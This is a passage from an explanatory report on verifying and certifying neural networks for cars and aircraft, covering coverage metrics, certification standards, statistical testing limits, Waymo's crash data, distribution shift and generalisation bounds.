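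Tests based on requirements carry over best to neural networks, because a tester needs only an input and the correct output. But engineers learn less from each test. In the spoiler program, they can see from the code that the cabin temperature has no effect, so they don't need to repeat the tests at every temperature. They have no such grounds for assuming that a network treats similar images alike. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) show in *DeepXplore* a road scene in which a steering network correctly turned left. When they darkened the image slightly, the network turned right, into the guardrail.

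Structural coverage loses almost all its value as a test measure for neural networks. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and every line of code ran in all 15. For most of the networks, a single input was enough to run every line. A network passes every input through the same instructions, with few of the branches that make ordinary programs hard to cover.

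Even MC/DC may not show whether a network has learned anything. A typical branch in inference code replaces negative values with zero. One image usually produces both positive and negative values inside the network, so it exercises both outcomes of the branch. Because the branch's decision has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC. An untrained network with random weights could achieve the same full coverage.

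### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the network's neurons instead of its code. A neuron is one of the small calculating units that make up a network, and its output is a number. Their measure, neuron coverage, is

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

The ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues argued that low coverage leaves much of what a network has learned untested. For example, if some neurons respond to noses and others to the colour red, ordinary photographs may never test how the network handles a clown's red nose.

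Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, altered images to make similar networks disagree while activating more neurons. It found thousands of errors, but this did not show that neuron coverage had helped to find them. In three trials on handwritten digits, DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it also aimed for higher coverage. Pei and colleagues valued these smaller sets more because the images were more varied, and developers learn little from many near-copies of one failure.

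Another problem is that neuron coverage depends on the chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same input yields 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75, and neither threshold corresponds to anything in a requirement.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

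Researchers who proposed finer versions of neuron coverage tested them by adding adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network, to a test set. Coverage rose, which they took as evidence that coverage reflects how well a test set reveals faults. But Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, noticed that the test sets had also grown. They started with 5,000 ordinary images, which gave 58.5% coverage on one of the finer measures. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

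Chen and colleagues therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed. They compared seven coverage measures on nine networks that recognise images, steer cars or recognise speech. For each network, they drew 500 test sets of 1,000 ordinary inputs and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that the network got wrong. They found no significant correlation in 45 of the 61 combinations of network and measure, a weak positive correlation in 13, and a negative correlation in three.

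One suggested reason for caution is that many of the networks made so few errors on ordinary inputs that the test sets hardly differed. But this can't explain the results for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because they got about a third of the images wrong. For those two networks, none of the seven measures had a correlation above 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match.

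To raise neuron coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that pushed more neurons to activate. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The experiment counted successful attacks as "faults", so on its own it is weak evidence about errors on ordinary roads, but Chen and colleagues found similar results on ordinary inputs.

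Other studies mostly agree. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that coverage and faults were rarely significantly correlated. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), earlier methods probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and high coverage contributed little.

Some results are more favourable to coverage measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than direct attacks. But retraining the network on direct attacks did not repair the defects those searches found, so they seem to be of a different kind. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that when tests covered more of a network's "critical pathways", a larger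 share of them failed. The method is meant to help developers locate faults, and a measure that does this may not show when they have tested enough.

Chen and colleagues had some success with surprise coverage, which compares the network's internal response to a test input with its responses to the training data. One version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples for five of the nine networks. But the measure depends on a cut-off for excluding irrelevant inputs, and there is no clear guidance on where to set it. Lowering the cut-off changed the correlation for one network and type of attack from 0.71 to −0.86.

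A more recent measure, Neural Coverage, avoids thresholds by calculating how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5.

The designers of Neural Coverage suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. For example, starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide programs that generate tests.

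Even a measure that reliably found faults would not fully replace structural coverage. An engineer can read a line of ordinary code that never runs during testing and decide whether to add a test, write a requirement or delete the line. But nobody knows which requirement, if any, a neuron serves, so an engineer who finds one that never activates can't tell what is missing.

### How much of the existing standards still applies

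Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked the software techniques in the road-vehicle standard one at a time. They counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture in the usual way. They sorted the 34 unit techniques into three groups:

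- Some work unchanged. Testers can try extreme input values on a network as they would on any program, or inject faults by breaking connections between neurons.
- Others need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues go through a program's logic together, which they can't do directly with a network.
- About 40% don't apply at all. For example, the standard discourages using one variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no variable names in this sense.

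The 40% figure counts techniques without weighting them, so a naming rule counts as much as a major test method. It also assumes that the software is divided into separate units. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no separate units to check, and Salay and colleagues advise against allowing this design under the standard. Where a technique doesn't apply, they recommend that the standard state the technique's purpose instead. For example, the naming rule exists to make code easier to understand, so the standard could require accepted ways of making any type of component easier to understand.

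Aviation has a similar analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as AIR6988, assesses whether the existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. The European standards body EUROCAE published it as ER-022. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its main concerns:

- The current standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware were not designed for specifications made of data, or for the uncertainty these bring.
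- Developers can't capture requirements, trace them or describe the design in the usual way.
- Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour.
- Conventional checks are worse at predicting and detecting such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to explain what the system does.
- Engineers describe a network's performance in probabilities, and the conventional systems around it have to allow for that.

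The most serious concern for software assurance is detecting unintended behaviour, because tracing and structural coverage together do this in ordinary code. AIR6988 sets out what a new standard would need, and committees have since been drafting that standard, ED-324.

### What survives

Configuration control, keeping an exact record of every version, applies to neural networks almost unchanged. After training, developers can freeze the weights and store them with the data and settings that produced them. An inspector can then check that the file on the aircraft is the one that passed the tests. This works only if the network stops learning before it enters service, and the first US approvals will be limited to such networks.

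Retraining a neural network is harder to control than changing ordinary code. When engineers edit one line of code, they can often work out which functions the edit affects and repeat only the tests for those functions. But as Salay and colleagues note, training can produce a very different network even from the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

Tool qualification also still applies to neural networks. Engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it have to show that they can trust the tool. For a network, that tool could be the training software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to qualify this software if they want credit for the training process, but prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and check the finished network instead. A fault in the training software matters less if thorough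 tests of the network would reveal its effects.

Unlike ordinary software, a neural network needs another performance check after it is converted into the deployed program. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, perhaps with less precise numbers. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and the score for "pedestrian" falls from 0.501 to 0.499 after conversion, the converted network misses a pedestrian that the original detected. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend evidence of performance during development, when the trained network is complete, and after conversion into the program that will run. The inference code still goes through DO-178C as usual.

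Independent verification remains useful too, provided the separate team follows the National Academies' advice and collects its own test data.

### An older criticism of process evidence

Code-based assurance never measured how often ordinary software fails either. Rapita Systems lists the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours beside level A, but none of the 71 objectives requires developers to measure the software's failure rate. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 takes the same approach. It relies on developers working with enough rigour to make the remaining risk acceptable and does not focus on measuring error rates.

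The link between code coverage and faults is uncertain for ordinary software too. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their results with earlier research suggesting that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects. It would therefore be unfair to reject neural networks for lacking a proven connection between process and failure rate, since ordinary software also lacks one.

Even if the criticism is right, engineers have better grounds for trusting ordinary code than a new neural network. They can read ordinary code and reason about cases that no test has reached, and commercial aviation has decades of experience with software developed this way. They can't reason about a new network in the same way, and it has no comparable record of use.

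Engineers can estimate a network's error rate from tests, but Salay and colleagues warn that even an accurate estimate may differ from the system's error rate in service.

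## How much testing shows how low a failure rate

Because a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, developers depend heavily on testing the finished component. The lower the failure rate they want to rule out, the more tests they need. A small fleet can complete enough tests for some limits in a month, but the strictest limits require more testing than anyone could ever complete.

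### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean run can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run unlikely. If they want 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%. Calling that probability *a*, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*, which gives

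n ≥ ln(a) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. For 99% confidence they need about 4.6/*p*.

The illustrative pedestrian requirement allowed 2 failures in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. To meet it, a product has to get through about 15,000 encounters without a failure. If it fails once, the testers must also count the probability of exactly one failure:

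(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This raises the number of trials to about 4.7/*p*, or 23,700 encounters. Two failures raise it to 6.3/*p*.

The testers have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 3/*p* trials but extend the test to 4.7/*p* after one failure, a product exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The rule can also reject good products. A product with a tenth of the allowed failure rate still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3/*p* trials.

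The assumption of independence is hard to meet because each trial has to be a random draw from the conditions of use. For example, 15,000 encounters with the same three simulated people would not count as 15,000 trials. The result also holds only while those conditions stay the same, and the National Academies observe that they inevitably change in real applications. The assumption fails entirely when an attacker chooses the inputs.

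### From 30,000 hours to 340,000 years

The rule gives very different answers for three limits that engineers and regulators discuss.

| Limit to demonstrate | Needed with no failure | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 47,000 hours |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

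A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would complete 30,000 hours in a month. One failure per 10,000 hours is also the limit for automated driving in a planned international standard, according to a Chinese researcher cited in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026).

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to safety* that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the rate on US roads. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before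 cars go on sale.

Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the limit is less strict than it may look.

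### Two arguments from 1993

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish software failure rates below about one failure per 10 million hours. They considered both plain testing and methods meant to require less testing.

In one such method, testers repeatedly run a program until it fails and repair the fault, then extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. But testers would need more than 300,000 years to find the 23rd fault alone.

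Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

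Another method runs several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can verify the independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two fail together once in 10 million hours because some inputs are hard for every team. Joint failures would then be hundreds of times more common than if the versions failed independently, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal none. In experiments with less reliable programs, where joint failures were common enough to count, versions failed together much more often than they would have if they were independent.

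Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the observer's side. They imagined someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and calculated the probability that it will run for another *t* hours:

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. They give a 95% chance of no failure for only about the next 53 hours. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

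An observer with other evidence can start from a stronger belief, but then most of the conclusion may come from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can claim about software depends on the system and the evidence. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, for example, is very different from air traffic control. They reject many readers' interpretation of the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at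 least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use earlier evidence without claiming to know more than they do. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a method in which the assessor states only a partial belief about the failure rate and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

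For example, an expert may be 99% sure that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The most pessimistic reading is that it fails exactly that often if the expert is right, and always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 99. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim about the system would hardly help unless the expert also became more certain.

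Tests reduce the doubt, because a system that always failed would fail the first one. They reduce it most when the assessor has reason to think the system may contain no faults. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* develops an approach based on that possibility. Suppose a system passes 30,000 demands. An assessor who was 50% sure beforehand that the system was perfect, and assumed the worst about everything else, can put the chance of failure on the next demand at no more than about 1 in 108,000. If the assessor was 90% sure, the limit is about 1 in 760,000.

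This could work for a short program that engineers have proved correct. It is much less useful for a network that recognises pedestrians, since its developers usually know that it makes mistakes. The assessor would need a different belief, for instance about the whole car, and evidence for it.

### Testing in simulation

Simulators can run many tests at once, and developers can fill them with difficult situations. Statisticians call the second technique importance sampling. Testers make rare, dangerous encounters more common than they are on the road, and then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

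weight = how often the encounter occurs on the road ÷ how often it occurs in the test

Suppose a car is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in a million. Showing this by plain testing takes 3 million encounters without a failure. Now suppose the car fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a situation that arises in one encounter in 1,000. The testers then have to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 of those encounters, which takes 3,000 tests without a failure.

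The thousandfold reduction in testing depends on the testers' assumptions. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the testers assume, the car could fail ten times as often as they claim. The testers also assume that ordinary encounters are harmless. Without other evidence for this, they need to test about 3 million ordinary encounters to rule out a failure rate of one in a million in those encounters, which eliminates the reduction.

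Mechanical engineers often have such grounds, since a bridge that holds a heavy lorry will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually lacks this continuity, because specific and unexpected combinations of events make it fail. Neural networks can be just as erratic. Slightly darkening a picture was enough to make Pei and colleagues' steering network err, and few testers would have listed that change as dangerous.

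The amount that simulation can speed up testing also depends on how often the system makes a decision. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for a system that fails in one of every billion ten-hour missions, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing. One that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller or a car's camera system might, would need 1.14 million years.

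Thousands of computers can now share that work. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011, cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible, but then the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce the failure that matters, running a trillion simulated miles will not reduce that chance.

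In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for assessing such simulators, ISO/PAS 34506. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under new United Nations rules, which require them to combine virtual, track and road tests and show their test environments are credible. A common method should make weak simulators easier to spot, but developers can't use it to find situations they forgot to simulate.

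### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Once a product is in use, its fleet can collect mileage that no test programme could afford. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

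| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file under federal rules, and counts them regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

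The difference is probably not due to chance. The percentages imply three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be high enough to produce 7.8 over that distance, which is still less than a seventh of the human figure.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure.

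To make the comparison fair, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of hundreds of incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. They acknowledge this judgment is subjective, and they could not adjust for the time of day.

The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, but the IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain the low figure. Most of the difference between Waymo's percentages for San Francisco and Phoenix comes from the human injury rates, which are 6.71 and 1.95 per million miles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56.

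Streetsblog also objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its cars' effect on current roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

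Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association wants reliable data on the cost and causes of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

The figures also don't measure other companies' crash rates. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate without their mileage.

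Within these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused much less harm per mile than human drivers would have. The evidence applies to the whole service, including the staff who advise cars remotely, and not to any one network inside it. It became available only after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

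### Near misses and other substitutes

Even Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on the national death rate, which includes motorways and country roads.

Developers can estimate the death rate sooner by counting milder events, such as minor crashes or near misses. If there is one death for every 10,000 near misses, they can divide the number of near misses by 10,000 to estimate the number of deaths. This works only if the automated car has the same ratio of deaths to near misses as the drivers whose data they used.

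Waymo's data suggest that such ratios can change. In the benchmark for human drivers, about one in 18 injury crashes causes serious injury or death. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes. At the human ratio, about ten of them would have been serious, but three were. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have made the cars look more dangerous than they were. The comparison is rough, because only one of the two human figures includes a correction for unreported crashes.

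It could just as easily make them look safer. Developers often find near misses by searching for hard braking. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so the search will miss the incident if the pedestrian jumps clear. Substitutes are most useful when developers can explain how the milder event leads to the severe one, and check that explanation against the severe crashes that do occur.

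### What an update does to earlier miles

All of these calculations assume that the product stays the same. Waymo's comparison combines every version of its software and hardware since driverless service began. The company says that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for reliable statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service's past effect, but it doesn't isolate the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers ride in.

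Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. To be sure that a repaired program is as good as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure from the repair. Retraining a neural network makes this harder because it can change the whole network.

If developers discard all earlier evidence with each update, they can't show much before the next one. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, each version would have about 16 injury crashes, so developers would probably notice if the rate doubled. If there were no serious injuries, that would rule out only rates above one in 8 million miles, which is not far below the human rate of about one in 5 million. For deaths,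 the mileage would be less than a tenth of what developers need.

Developers can instead argue that their process for approving updates is sound, because every earlier version turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a record is worth to someone with no other information:

probability that the next version succeeds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where *n* is the number of versions so far, all of them successful. After ten good versions, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next will fall short, and after 50, about one in 52. Developers can improve on this by keeping each change small and testing the new version on situations that the old one handled well. However many miles the earlier versions have driven, the claim for the new one can be no stronger than the evidence that the update did no harm.

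## Evidence that performance holds when conditions change

A product's earlier test results can stop applying even if nobody updates it, because the conditions around it change. The calculations for test mileage all assume that the test cases are drawn at random from the conditions of use. If they aren't, an error rate that is correct for the test data can be badly wrong in use. Engineers call this mismatch between test data and conditions of use distribution shift.

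The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project examined an Airbus speech recogniser that turns air traffic controllers' spoken instructions into text. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the project under EASA's management from 2022 to 2024 to find practical ways of meeting the agency's guidance on machine learning. According to EASA (2024), the recogniser performed excellently on recordings from the French airports that had supplied its training data, but poorly on recordings from other airports. The team suspected that it had adapted too closely to a few airports, with their particular microphones and background noise.

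### Three causes of distribution shift

The National Academies distinguish three causes of distribution shift, and developers need different data to deal with each.

The training data may leave out part of the ODD. For example, a network trained on clear photographs of stop signs has difficulty recognising them in harsh conditions. The Airbus recogniser probably had such a gap, and so did SMIRK's networks, whose training data included no road workers. Once developers know about a gap, they can fill it by collecting the missing data.

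Simulation can also cause a shift. Developers often train on simulated data because dangerous situations are rare and hard to record, but simulated rain or clothing may differ from the real thing in ways that people overlook and a network detects. More pictures from the same simulator would share its flaws, so developers need real recordings for comparison. SMIRK's team had none, so its results can't show how much worse the system would do on a road.

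Finally, the mix of cases can change, even if the training data included every kind of case. Networks tend to do worse on cases that were rare in training, so errors increase when those cases become more common. The National Academies say this is a frequent problem when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

Suppose the system gets 1% of common cases and 20% of rare cases wrong. If 2% of patients are rare cases, its overall error rate is 1.4%. At a hospital where 20% of patients are rare cases, the same system has an error rate of 4.8%. To predict this rise, a developer needs to know the error rates for both common and rare cases, not just the average.

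### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a network relies on something that only tends to accompany the right answer. The classifier that used snow as evidence of a bear had learned a shortcut that ordinary test photographs would probably not have exposed.

The National Academies therefore want developers to test for shortcuts separately. In one kind of test, engineers change the background of a picture but not the animal. If the answer changes, the network was relying on the background. Other tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Developers can also prevent a shortcut by adding pictures of bears without snow to the training data.

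However, changing the snow only tests for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Highlighting tools can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but engineers have to inspect the results by hand, and the National Academies call for methods that need less labour. Researchers have also developed ways to learn only causal relationships. These often require controlled interventions, such as changing one factor while holding the others fixed, which can be hard to arrange in safety-critical settings.

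### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a network's true error rate exceeds its measured error rate by no more than a certain margin, with a stated level of confidence. The "true" rate is the average over all data from the same source as the sample. The simplest bound uses test data that played no part in developing the network:

margin = √( ln(1/a) ÷ 2n )

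Here *n* is the number of independent test cases and *a* is the accepted probability of being wrong. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that gets 2% of those cases wrong has a true error rate of at most about 3.2%.

Halving the margin of error on a measured error rate takes four times as many test cases. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* gives a two-sided bound, under which measuring an error rate to within 0.01 percentage points of its true value at 99% confidence would take 265 million test cases.

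This bound is also loose for very reliable components because it has to hold whatever the true error rate is. After 10,000 cases without a failure, it puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%, while the zero-failure rule puts it at 0.03%.

If developers compare several versions on the same test data and keep the best, they have to widen the margin, because one version may just have been lucky. For *k* versions it becomes

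margin = √( ln(k/a) ÷ 2n )

Choosing among 1,000 versions raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is a modest price.

### Bounds over a whole class of models

Some bounds are calculated from the network's errors on its training data and need no separate test data. They have to allow for the fact that training adjusts the weights to fit those data, in effect selecting, from all the networks the weights could describe, the one that fits best.

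For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, *k* is 2 to the power of 32 million. With 60,000 training pictures, the formula gives a margin of about 1,360 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless, which mathematicians call vacuous. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 1.1 billion pictures.

Researchers have devised less crude bounds, some of which account for how far training moved the weights from a starting guess, or how little the network changes when one training example changes. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained informative bounds for networks with a single hidden layer that classify small pictures of digits and clothing. Most earlier bounds of this type applied only to networks with randomised weights. Perception networks in vehicles are much deeper and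 process far more complex images.

EASA's guidance asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", which they then have to check against test data. The MLEAP team selected more than a dozen published generalisation bounds and tried them on pictures of clothing before moving on to aviation systems. Bounds calculated before training were vacuous for networks with very many weights. Those calculated after training were tighter, but still too loose to be useful for deep networks. In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks. They also warn that some of the measures behind these bounds correlate negatively with performance on new data, so developers who used them to compare designs could pick the worse one.

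EASA concluded that the methods did not provide satisfactory bounds and that researchers should investigate others. It considers generalisation essential for using AI in more critical functions.

The loose results matter less when a developer has enough test data to use the simple held-out bound, whose margin doesn't depend on the size of the network. A more serious limit is that both kinds of bound assume new data will come from the same source as the sample, which the MLEAP deliverable acknowledges is often untrue in practice. Even a very tight bound based on French recordings would not have predicted the Airbus recogniser's errors elsewhere.

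### Measuring whether data are complete

Developers who rely on a test score therefore need to show that their data match the ODD. EASA's project defined a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those in real use.

Making a dataset representative can conflict with including enough rare cases. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten wheelchair users, which is probably too few for training or testing. Including 1,000 would make them a hundred times as common in the set as in reality. Developers can keep a separate set for each goal, but they still need to know how common wheelchair users are.

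The MLEAP team found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 for testing. Most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and all needed expert interpretation. The team had listed more than 15 factors that influence these properties, such as how developers define the operational design domain (ODD), but no method could isolate even some of them.

One of the more direct methods searches for combinations of features that are missing from the data. It works best with a few features that each take a few values, and the result depends on a threshold the user chooses. Sound was much harder to work with. Researchers tried four ways of converting speech into numbers so they could compare recordings by meaning, but none captured the meaning.

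Expert judgment can also decide the result. When the team assessed data for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, it set the lowest realistic speed at 30 feet per second. The data included intruders at zero speed, so the team rated that feature inadequate. But such a system may well encounter a hovering helicopter, which has zero speed. The team noted that it was testing the method, not the validity of its limits. Still, a developer could get a different verdict on the same data by choosing another limit.

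Indirect measures of data quality can be misleading, as a detector for aircraft damage shows. Its data set had only 28 training images and three test images of lightning strikes, and the detector scored 41% on lightning strikes against a target of 95%. An off-the-shelf data checker flagged only two near-duplicates among the 28 training images. The team also studied which neurons became active on the test images, and wrote in its deliverable that the results hint at "a good degree of representativeness". Three images can't represent the ways lightning marks an aircraft, so this favourable result is a reason to distrust the neuron measure.

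### Benchmarks for natural change

Researchers also measure robustness directly by changing the conditions and testing again. ImageNet-C, from 2019, was long the standard benchmark for images. It applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, at five levels of severity (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025).

Other benchmarks use different pictures instead of damaged ones. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) lists ImageNet-V2, with 10,000 newly collected photographs, and ObjectNet, with 50,000 pictures of objects, many in unusual positions. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of familiar objects.

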